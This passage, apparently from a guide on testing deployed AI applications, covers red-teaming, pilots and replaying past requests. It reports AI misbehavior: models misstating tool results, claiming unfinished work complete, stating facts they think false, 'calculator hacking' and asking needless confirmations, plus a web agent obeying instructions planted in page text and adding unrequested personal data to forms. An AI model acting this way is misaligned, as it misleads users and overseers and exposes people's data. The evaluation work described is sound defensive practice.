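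Fourtitude, a Malaysian company that builds a customer service chatbot for utilities and public agencies, worried that a model trained abroad might offend local religious, racial or cultural sensitivities. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), the testing firm AIDX had trouble obtaining the necessary local knowledge, so Fourtitude supplied 68 test questions on 34 topics. Such knowledge helps reviewers notice biases that someone from another country could easily miss. For example, Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that in a separate exercise by Singapore's media regulator, models assumed people from northern Malaysia had more traditional views on marriage than people from the south.

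Even with local questions, Fourtitude and AIDX found a gray zone between acceptable and unacceptable answers. They also had difficulty separating proper refusals from unhelpful ones. The airport's separate check for over-refusal was a good idea, because a chatbot that refused every question about religion would avoid offending people but wouldn't help them. Human experts reviewed only high-risk answers that the software had given low safety scores. This saved time, but an offensive answer with a high score would never have reached them. Adding a few random high-scoring answers to their review would have covered that gap.

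The third application, Tookitaki's FinMate, summarizes alerts about possible money laundering for investigators at financial institutions. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes 400 test summaries, 100 of which used deliberately damaged records. The tester, Resaro, put nonsense in empty fields, misspelled names, entered negative ages and made related fields contradict each other. Because the records were synthetic, Resaro knew the true facts and could use software to check which facts the summaries got wrong or left out.

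When records are damaged, a deployer has to decide what the right output is. If a record gives a customer's age as −34, a faithful summary repeats it, but an investigator would presumably want a warning. One lesson from the tests was that an application's instructions should state how to handle such anomalies. Resaro had no real client data, so it couldn't tell from the tests how often investigators would encounter records like these.

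### Turning a find into a repeatable test

According to *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), red-teaming is often episodic, so a team may find a serious failure that nobody checks for in later versions. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the renewal claim and a frozen copy of the policy as a permanent test, in which ordinary software checks that the letter gives a deductible of $500. It should also keep the variations that passed, because otherwise a developer could make the test pass by having the assistant always quote the old deductible.

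The insurer should then run the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents, because upgrades can bring back old failures or cause new ones. Of the 376 requests in the exercise by Chang and colleagues, 81 were answered appropriately by GPT-3.5 but wrongly by at least one newer version. The insurer should test repairs the same way. Lopez and colleagues found that in three models, simple changes to the prompt, such as saying the clinician wasn't confident, recovered most or all of the diagnoses lost to misleading opinions. But with one of the changes, GPT-5 repeated 52% of the potentially fatal steps, up from 41%.

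A failure may also disappear without any repair. Two to four months after their workshop, Balazadeh and colleagues repeated the requests on the models that had originally failed, and only 27 of 37 failures recurred. The companies may have updated GPT-4o and Gemini in the meantime, but four of the 11 failures in the two open models, which a user can keep unchanged, didn't recur either. People record a case because it failed, so some of the recorded cases will have failed by chance. If an insurer reruns its recorded failures once on a new model and a quarter don't recur, the new model may be no better. Running each case about ten times on the current application first would give the insurer a fair baseline.

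### Why a hit rate is not a failure rate

Of the 1,504 answers that Chang and colleagues collected, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. As with the claims handler's 50 awkward claims, this isn't the rate in ordinary use, because the participants wrote their requests to expose weaknesses. A more ingenious team would have got a higher percentage from the same models, and a team that rewrote every case until it failed would reach 100%. Balazadeh and colleagues note that they couldn't assess how common harmful answers are, because their participants reported only the failures.

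The figure also depends on what counts as a hit. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of the harmful suggestions a model repeated at least once in 20 runs, and how many it repeated in more than half of them. These are the averages across all 21 configurations:

| Severity of the suggested step | Repeated at least once | Repeated in more than half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
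| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Potentially fatal | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column is useful for finding faults, since it's worth knowing if a model gives fatal advice even once in 20 runs. But it would greatly exaggerate how often a clinician who made the same mistake would get that advice. Neither column shows how often clinicians make such mistakes.

Hit rates can mislead in comparisons between models too. If handlers write their cases while watching model A, they will keep the ones that A fails, and model B will look better on the same cases. A fair comparison requires cases that the handlers wrote without seeing either model's answers, or equal effort to find failures in each model.

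### Estimating the frequency afterwards

Once an expert has identified a trigger, the insurer can search its ordinary letters for it. The frequency of the failure is then

share of letters with the trigger × failure rate among those letters

Suppose the claim system shows that for 60 of the month's 20,000 letters, the policy was renewed with a different deductible between the loss and the report. Reviewers read all 60 and find the wrong deductible in 27, or 45%. The error therefore occurs in 0.3% × 45%, or 0.135%, of all letters. The 45% failure rate is only about half the rate the handler saw in the test claims, perhaps because many real customers state the date of the loss more clearly. Organizations therefore need real traffic to measure both how often the trigger occurs and how often the model fails when it does.

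At five minutes a letter, this count takes five hours. A random sample of 300 letters would take 25 hours and have a one-in-three chance of including at least one of these errors. For a 95% chance of seeing one, reviewers would have to read about 2,200 random letters, which would take around 185 hours.

The estimate is a minimum because the same failure may have other, undiscovered triggers. Reading a random sample of letters that lack the trigger helps only a little. If 300 of them contain no wrong deductible, the error rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. That is about 200 letters a month, far more than the 27 that reviewers found.

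Some triggers are also harder to search for than dates. To find letters in which a handler's wrong opinion misled the assistant, the insurer would need a keyword search or a model grader to pick out notes that contain an opinion, and then a person to decide which opinions were wrong. Any notes the search misses will lower the count. An insurer that hasn't launched its assistant yet can still count how often the trigger appears in old claims, which is the first half of the calculation.

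### What expert time buys

The workshop by Balazadeh and colleagues used about 92 person-hours to find 32 failing requests, or nearly three hours each, not counting preparation and analysis. By comparison, the insurer's reviewers found 27 faulty letters in 25 hours of random reading. Expert red-teaming takes a lot of time per error found, but it is worth that time when it finds a severe kind of error that random reading would probably miss.

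Carefully built test cases take more of experts' time. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), a study of whether models can trace complex legal logic, lawyers planted serious but inconspicuous flaws in existing legislation. In one case, they altered definitions slightly so that the law no longer covered conduct that should have been illegal. Each case took a lawyer three to ten hours, so a law firm that wanted 50 similar ones to test a contract assistant would need 150 to 500 hours. The Tookitaki tests took about 150 hours, 30 from Tookitaki and 120 from Resaro, for 400 summaries and 300 questions to a chatbot. Software can produce many more cases with little effort once somebody knows what a good one looks like. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, one practitioner said that experts from different fields have to write the first cases before automated tools can take over. AI Verify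 Foundation found that organizations often underestimate how much of their experts' time testing will need.

Experts also tend to find problems in their own area. Balazadeh and colleagues note that many medical specialties had no representative at their workshop, and Chang and colleagues used only English requests and had no clinical ethicist among their reviewers. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that members of the public may reveal uses that experts don't anticipate. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to explain a letter to their teenage son, a request that a claims handler would probably never think of.

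There is little direct evidence on how the failures that experts find differ from those that non-experts find. In mixed groups, Chang and colleagues had the impression that participants with medical backgrounds contributed clinically relevant and ethically difficult scenarios, while technical participants contributed ways of testing a model's limits, but they did not measure this difference. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise for a US government partner in which the organizers picked testers for office software from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier red-teaming event. These testers are clearly good at making models fail, but an agency would still need its own staff to judge which failures matter in their work.

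A search that finds no faults is weak evidence that an application is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. The insurer could record who searched, for how long and in which kinds of claim, so that a later team knows where nobody has looked. It could also spread the work out over time. Two handlers who spend an afternoon each month on new policies and recent complaints would probably find more than a large team that meets once before launch, because the claims and the application both keep changing.

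## Pilot audits before full use

Experts can find claims on which the insurer's assistant fails, but deliberately difficult test claims reveal little about how it performs in an ordinary week. A pilot tries the application on real cases before many people depend on it, so its mistakes do less harm. The insurer could run a pilot in four ways.

In a test on past records, the assistant drafts letters for old claims, and reviewers compare them with answers experts have agreed on. In silent running, it drafts a letter for every new claim while the handlers keep writing their own, and only the reviewers see the drafts. In a limited release, a few handlers check the assistant's letters and send them to customers. In an outside audit, a firm, which had no part in building the application, designs and runs the tests. These forms can overlap, since an outside firm may well use past records.

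| Form of pilot | Errors it reveals best | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Wrong or missing facts, where experts know the right answer | Failures on new kinds of case |
| Silent running | Failures caused by today's cases and live data | Errors that depend on how staff use the drafts |
| Limited release | Errors that staff cause, overlook or fail to correct | Rare failures, and errors that no user notices |
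| Outside audit | Failures that the organization's own team has stopped seeing | Breaches of local rules that nobody told the testers about |

Past records are convenient, but they can make the assistant look more capable than it is. An old claim file may include a surveyor's report that arrived two weeks after the handler wrote the letter, so the insurer has to restore each file to its state on the day of the letter.

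Silent running avoids this problem because the assistant and the handler see the same file at the same time. But the correct answers aren't known in advance. Suppose the assistant's draft differs in substance from the handler's letter on 50 of 400 claims. A senior handler, who doesn't know which letter the assistant wrote, finds the assistant wrong on 28, the handler wrong on 14 and both letters acceptable on eight. An insurer that counted every difference as the assistant's error would record 50 errors instead of 28. The senior handler should also read some pairs that agree, because both letters may omit the same exclusion.

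For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents to work (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps). One team's setup is close to silent running. Its agent investigates faults in a computer system and writes bug reports for engineers to review. The agent can read the live system but can't change it, so a wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time and does no further damage.

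### A test on hospital records

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models on the records of 183 patients screened or treated for breast cancer at Finnish hospitals. The questions asked for facts such as which side a tumor was on, and an oncologist had already supplied the answers. According to an automatic grader, the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, got 95.3% of 1,664 questions right. The oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers the grader had marked wrong.

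| Oncologist's verdict | Answers | Share of all 1,664 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong, but clinically insignificant | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong and clinically significant | 48 | 2.9% |

The review improved the inventory by removing false alarms and showing that about three quarters of the real errors could matter to a patient. But it covered only the flagged answers, so 48 errors is a minimum. If the grader had wrongly passed 1% of the other 1,586 answers, there would be about 16 more errors. Checking a random sample of the passed answers would have given some idea of how many errors the grader missed.

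Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked every question in a second wording. In 38 cases, the model was right with one wording and wrong with the other. After expert review, 35 of these cases remained, 16 of which involved a clinically significant error. A deployer can repeat this check without much expert time, because experts need to read only the pairs of answers that conflict.

The researchers' choice of questions probably made the task easier. The oncologist answered 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer to 1,685 (87.4%). The researchers dropped the other 242 because they couldn't grade a model against an answer the expert had changed. But these questions probably concerned the least clear records, where a model is also more likely to go wrong. A hospital that runs such a test could keep these questions in a separate group and have two experts discuss them, because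 its staff will ask about unclear records too.

The study also shows why an organization should pilot exactly the version it plans to run. Hospitals can store a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell only to 92.1% at 4-bit precision but to 65.1% at 8-bit precision, even though 8-bit precision keeps more detail.

### Checking the steps in between

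A right answer can hide an error made in reaching it. Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, found examples when it took part in the country's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired deployers with outside testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the case.

The hospital's application reads reports on colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) and on any tissue that doctors removed. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when to examine the patient again according to US guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the application on a large scale without a person checking every summary. It already had an automatic score for the quality of the summaries but wasn't sure the score was reliable. AI Verify Foundation notes that such scores may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong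 number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

The testing firm SoftServe used about 100 past reports for which experts had recorded the right facts and recommendations. It compared the application's facts with the experts' facts, and then did the same for the recommendations. It also wrote the guidelines as ordinary software, which could work out the recommendation that followed from any set of facts. The combination of results suggests where an error arose:

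| Extracted facts | Recommendation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error |
| Right | Wrong | The application misapplied the guidelines |
| Wrong | Wrong | The application misread the report |
| Wrong | Right | The application misread the report, but it made no difference this time |

SoftServe found cases where a correct recommendation was based on wrong facts. This can happen because different facts can lead to the same recommendation. Suppose a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if the patient has many polyps or one large one. An application that undercounts the polyps but notices a large one will still give the right recommendation. If the next patient has many small polyps, the same error could delay a needed examination. A test that checked only the recommendations would pass the first case and miss the error that could affect the second patient.

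The findings also suggested extracting the facts one at a time, which appeared much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, as the application did. However, the pilot wasn't a controlled comparison of the two methods. SoftServe also proposed that the application quote the passage behind each fact so that a reviewer could check it quickly.

Some mismatches came from the test itself, because SoftServe's version of the guidelines lacked a few unusual cases. A doctor therefore had to review the mismatches before anyone blamed the application. The exercise took about 30 hours, but the testers concluded that 100 reports couldn't represent all the variety in such documents.

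The insurer could split its own test in the same way. Reviewers would check whether the search step fetched the exclusions page, whether the model picked the exclusion that applies, and whether the letter mentions it. Four of the 17 deployer-tester pairs in Singapore had trouble testing this way because they couldn't see enough of what happened inside the application. A deployer buying an application would do well to ask for full traces before signing the contract.

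### A week with 22 radiologists

An organization can't learn from past records what staff will ask a model for or which errors they will notice. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, report a limited release at University Hospital Bonn in July 2025. For seven days, 22 radiologists, most still in training, could use the open model DeepSeek-R1 with ten ready-made prompts whenever they thought it would help. Afterwards they answered a survey about any critical errors they had seen, defined as invented, missing or incorrect statements that could harm a patient if left uncorrected.

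| Task | Radiologists who used it | Saw one critical error | Saw several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a conclusion from findings | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Structuring a CT report | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Correcting language | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendations from guidelines | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 0 | 0 |
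| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing emails | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks an existing text than when it writes something new, such as a report's conclusion. That is plausible, and the radiologists also rated the conclusions lowest for quality. But two of the four tasks with critical errors, correcting and structuring reports, consist of reworking a text. The share of users who saw an error was also slightly higher for structuring (one of five) than for conclusions (three of 16), though both groups are too small to show which task is more error-prone.

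The table counts radiologists, not outputs, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. One user may have drafted two conclusions that week and another 30. The zeros are also weak evidence. Only two people tried translation, and although neither saw a critical error, the 95% upper limit on the share of such users who would see one in a week is 78%. For language correction, with 13 users, the limit is 21%.

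The hospital now offers more than 10,000 employees a model service built on the same infrastructure. The pilot gives the hospital a good list of tasks to watch, starting with conclusions. To add failure frequencies to the inventory, the hospital would have to save a random sample of outputs for each task and have radiologists check them against the scans or reports.

### GOV.UK Chat's staged release

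The British government released GOV.UK Chat in more stages. The chatbot answers questions using the guidance on the government's website. According to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the first three phases were internal and included red-teaming by officials. A dozen users tried the chatbot next, and then the team invited 1,000.

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the two public pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. On March 26, 2026, the chatbot became available to all app users, without publicity. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions between then and the official launch on May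 14, with the same level of performance as in the latest pilot.

Each stage let the team fix problems before more people used the chatbot. During the web pilot, for example, some people got no answer because their questions were too ambiguous. The team had the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Accuracy has risen from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. The Government Digital Service attributes this rise to its data scientists' work and to better models. If the 90% counts only questions that the chatbot answered, about 79% of questions within its scope got an accurate answer (90% of 88%).

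The assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. Inaccurate answers often cover only part of a question, so many of the errors are probably omissions. Omissions can be serious. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported answer in which the chatbot left out a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied.

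The published results don't divide the inaccurate answers by type, which makes them less useful to another agency that wants to know how many answers leave out a condition and how many state a false one. The team could probably make this division, since Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria. The other four criteria are whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, whether they address the question, how consistent they are, and whether they could embarrass the government. Each change had to improve at least one of the six without making any of the others worse. The team also avoided fixes for single questions, because the chatbot covers too many topics for that to work.

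A large pilot reveals rare errors only if someone checks the answers. People asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, but reviewers scored only 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. If one answer in 1,000 had contained a dangerous mistake, users would have received about 24 such answers, but a random sample of 1,084 answers would have had a 66% chance of including at least one.

### Singapore's outside audits

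Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025), which includes the hospital's colonoscopy application, is the broadest public account of how outside testers examine deployers' applications. It matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. The rules excluded prototypes and required testers to examine the whole application, not just the model. Most of the applications were already in use when they were audited. According to AI Verify Foundation, nine were in full production, seven were open to a limited group of users and one was still in testing. In 12 of the 17, a person checked or acted on the output.

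Deployers picked the risks that mattered most to them and tested as many as they had time for. Inaccuracy, including incomplete and unstable answers, came up for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use came up for nine each. Reputational damage and unfair bias came up for five each, security and improper data disclosure for three each, and too little openness toward users for one.

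Testers used invented edge cases for ten applications, application-specific data for nine, red-teaming for seven and ready-made benchmarks for five. These numbers come from the foundation's chart, although its summary lists application-specific data as the most common. The order of the top two means little because the categories overlap: edge cases invented for an airport chatbot are also specific to it. The low number for benchmarks is more informative, since testers used them for general risks such as offensive content but not to check whether answers drawn from a deployer's own documents were right.

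The counts of graders also differ between the foundation's table and its text:

| Grader | Applications, from the table | Applications, from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 14 | 13 |
| Model graders | 13 | 14 |
| Fixed rules in software | 9 | 10 |
| Smaller models | 4 | 4 |

Most testers used both human and model graders, and usually had people check the model graders' verdicts. They also had to decide what each score measured. A "faithfulness" score, for example, may measure whether the source supports a statement, or only whether the source doesn't contradict it. A claim letter that offers a free inspection the policy never mentions would fail under the first definition but pass under the second.

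Most tests used a few hundred cases, too few to catch very rare failures, though two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds of hours. For 13 of the 17 applications, finding or creating suitable test data was a major difficulty. Past records often needed new labels from experts, privacy rules restricted what deployers could share, and some applications didn't keep detailed traces. An insurer that plans an audit should therefore start collecting and labeling claims well before the testers arrive.

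Because the organizers didn't ask for the test results, the pilot shows how organizations test but not how often their applications fail or which methods find the most errors. Not asking probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals.

A permanent program followed in July 2025. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) reports that the program added AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. By May 2026, AI Verify Foundation counted 30 applications from 14 sectors. The 13 newest include an internal chatbot at the technology arm of a Thai bank, which testers questioned in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written with Roman letters. Staff may write in any of these ways, so a test in standard Thai alone could miss failures. Changi General Hospital returned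 with a chatbot that tells junior doctors what local guidelines say about diagnosis, treatment and doses, where a single wrong number could do serious harm.

Outside testers have no stake in the application's success, and they bring experience from other organizations. But they depend on the deployer for access and local knowledge, as Fourtitude's tester did in Malaysia. The deployer also has to judge whether the tester is competent. In May 2026 Singapore announced a program to accredit testing firms, which should make this judgment easier.

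### Trials of agents that use websites

An application that takes actions can fail in ways that don't appear in its final output. From August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies spent about four months testing agents that operate websites as a person would. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the three uses: checking government websites for faults, running safety tests on chatbots and helping people apply for social assistance.

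For the website checks, the testers planted faults such as inactive pages and filler text. The agent identified them correctly, though natural faults may be harder to spot.

Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reports that, in tests on social assistance applications, the testers gave the agent personal information that the form didn't require, to see whether it would leave this out. In a significant number of cases, the agent put some of the extra information in the form, though it occasionally asked a person first. A reviewer who checked only whether the required fields were correct would have passed those forms. The agent also sometimes mistook text on a page for an instruction and went to other websites that might have been malicious. A reviewer needs the trace of every page the agent visited to notice this.

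In the chatbot tests, the model's content filters blocked some of the harmful prompts the agent was supposed to send. If testers overlook this, they may conclude that a chatbot resisted 100 attacks when it received only 60. They should therefore count how many prompts reached the chatbot before counting how many it handled well.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends matching human checks to the risk. A person should approve risky actions in advance, while a later review may be enough for less risky, reversible ones. In a limited release, the insurer could have handlers approve every denial before it goes out, and could check a sample of the assistant's internal notes afterwards.

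### How common human review is

Organizations mostly rely on people to find errors, both in pilots and after launch. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, mainly between July and October 2025, and got answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% used human review, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 39% combined human review with model graders. Because so few people answered, the 95% interval for human review runs from 57% to 86%. The researchers also recruited largely through their own networks and events, so the true figure for all deployers could lie outside that range.

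The interviews help explain the reliance on people. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and experiments that gave different users different versions. Some had spent months having experts build test data because no public data existed for their field. Teams that used model graders sent experts the outputs with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of those with high scores.

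Only 39% of the surveyed teams compared their agent with the software or staff that did the job before. A pilot is a good time to make this comparison because the old process is still running. If 7% of the letters that handlers write themselves contain errors, the assistant's 9% error rate is only two percentage points higher than that of the existing process.

### Errors that a pilot leaves out

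A short pilot covers only the cases that arrive while it runs. The Bonn pilot lasted a week and was busiest on its first day, when people were presumably trying out something new. An insurer that ran a four-week pilot in May would miss January's claims for burst pipes. Some errors also take a long time to come to light. Pan and colleagues mention an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. Its developers learn of mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals. The best remedy for a short pilot is probably to also test the model on a full year of past claims, which would at least cover the seasons.

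Relying on volunteers can also distort a pilot's results. Keen users may write clearer requests and so see fewer errors, or they may try harder tasks and see more. In Bonn, the staff council agreed to the system on condition that its use stayed voluntary, so the radiologists could avoid tasks they didn't trust the model with. The insurer could choose claims for its pilot at random rather than let handlers pick them. If it can't, it should compare the pilot's mix of claims with the usual mix and reweight the results. Reweighting won't help if the volunteers never used the assistant for denials.

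Users' opinions are a poor substitute for checking the answers. In 2023, nearly 70% of users said the prototype of GOV.UK Chat was useful. In the recent app pilot, 73% said so, although measured accuracy had improved by 14 percentage points since the first benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and the 73% appears to come from only 45 responses. But a person who asks the government about a tax rule usually doesn't know the answer, and can easily find a wrong one useful.

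Staff who do know the work will correct many errors, but they may not record them. Suppose ten of the insurer's handlers use the assistant for a month. Afterwards an auditor picks 200 of its drafts at random, checks each against the claim file and finds 18 faulty. The auditor then looks up what the handlers did with them:

| What happened to the faulty draft | Drafts | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
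| Handler corrected it and logged the error | 4 | 2% |
| Handler corrected it without logging the error | 8 | 4% |
| Handler sent it with the error | 6 | 3% |
| All faulty drafts | 18 | 9% |

From the log alone, the insurer would estimate an error rate of 2%, but 9% of the drafts contain errors. If it checked only the letters that customers received, it would find errors in 3%. The insurer needs both of the last two figures. The 3% measures the harm to customers while handlers check every letter, and the 9% indicates what would happen if they stopped. If the insurer relied on the log and decided that checking was no longer worthwhile, the rate of faulty letters reaching customers would triple.

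Handlers who fix a date in ten seconds won't fill in a form about it. The application can automatically save the draft and the final letter for reviewers to compare, and offer a single button for the type of error. In Bonn, the staff council also ruled out collecting usage statistics to monitor employees. Other staff may have the same concern, since a record of corrected errors could be used to judge how well each handler checks. The insurer can attach the record to the letter and leave out the handler's name, because the inventory only needs to record what went wrong.

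## Replaying past requests through a new model

A pilot tests one version of an application, and its results start to go out of date when the supplier changes the model, which can happen within weeks. OpenAI described new or updated models in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on October 7, an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* on October 26, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) Few deployers could run a four-week pilot for every release. But a deployer with an application already in use has a record of real requests, and it can replay them through a new model to see how the model would answer before any customer does.

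### The five steps

Suppose the insurer's supplier offers a new version of the model behind the claims assistant. A replay would go like this:

1. The insurer draws a random sample of recent claims.
2. For each claim, it restores the material the assistant had when it wrote the letter, and removes the letter and everything that came later.
3. The new model writes its own letter from that material, under the same instructions.
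4. Reviewers look for unfamiliar kinds of error, add them to the inventory, freeze the definitions and count every kind. The resulting rates are forecasts.
5. If the insurer switches models, reviewers apply the same definitions to letters written for new claims and compare the real rates with the forecasts.

The last step is easy to skip, but without it the insurer can't tell how far to trust its next forecast.

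Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out this procedure and tested it at OpenAI. Their requests came from a chatbot, so the restored material included the earlier conversation with the old model, which the new model had to continue. Each replay stopped after one answer. If a new model asks a customer which of two policies she means, nobody replies, and reviewers have to decide whether the question was reasonable. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this didn't improve the estimates much. Unanswered questions aren't a problem for claim letters, which the assistant writes in a single response.

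### OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hateful text or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine include inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the live data, and made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect.

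For comparison, they used OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts, which are past requests that had made models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 kinds.

| Did the method predict whether the rate would rise or fall? | Replay | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Nine kinds, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
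| All 20 kinds, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 84% | Not available |

Replay did better, but there were only 13 cases, so the Wilson intervals are wide (67% to 99% for replay and 29% to 77% for the difficult prompts). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed any tests, so the prompts showed no direction of change. A score on difficult prompts, like a red team's hit rate, is not meant to show how often something happens in ordinary use.

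Replay also predicts how often failures occur. Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of failure for each of three new models), predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

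The correlation is weaker evidence for replay than it seems, because the real GPT-5.4 rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 messages, and any method that can separate common kinds of failure from rare ones will produce a high correlation over such a range. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for using the GPT-5.2 rates as the prediction.

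"Same rate as last time" was in fact the comparison that replay failed to beat. Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It won on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold and on only three of the nine that changed less. Here are six of the kinds, in cases per 100,000 messages:

| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
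|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted almost exactly how much misreporting of tool results would increase. The rate tripled, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But replay did worse than that forecast on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold, while assuming no change would have underestimated it only about threefold.

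A deployer can't know in advance which rates will change by 1.5-fold, so it can't use the 92% to judge how often a forecast of change will be right. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the real GPT-5.2 rate by at least 1.5-fold, and three of them had the direction of change wrong. Williams and colleagues got their better results on direction by replaying requests through both models and comparing the replayed rates. Flaws in the replay affect both models, so they partly cancel out. A deployer should do the same to predict direction, and use the old model's real rates as its starting estimate of the new model's rates.

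A model grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If it wrongly flagged some harmless answers, it probably did so both before and after release, so the forecast could look accurate even if both figures were wrong. OpenAI later noted that its grader for fabricated facts was less precise than the others.

Replay can also reveal errors that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed answers would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, involving a fairly common error and found in retrospect. OpenAI doesn't expect replay on this scale to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 20,000 letters a month, the insurer would take ten months to write 200,000.

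### Why a forecast misses

A forecast can miss because customers' requests have changed or because the replay differs from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 twice, once on the old requests from GPT-5.2's time and once on requests that GPT-5.4 itself had received. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (replay on old requests / replay on new requests) × (replay on new requests / real rate)

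Replaying requests from after the switch to a new model shows how much of the forecast's error came from changed requests and how much from an unfaithful test environment. Suppose an insurer replays May's claims through the new model and forecasts that 2% of letters will omit exclusions. After the switch, reviewers find omissions in 4.5% of July's letters. The insurer then replays July's claims and gets 3%. The actual rate was 2.25 times the forecast, with a factor of 1.5 due to the change in claims and another 1.5 due to differences between the replay and live use. Perhaps July brought more storm damage, and the live search step sometimes times out, which never happened in the replay.

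The two factors can also cancel each other out. If the July replay had given 3% and the real rate had been 2%, the May forecast would have matched the real rate exactly, by luck.

At OpenAI, the largest forecast errors arose mostly because the replay environment didn't match the production one. If it had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software behind ChatGPT. For a deployer, this means running the replay through the actual application, including its filters and search step, instead of sending the requests straight to the model.

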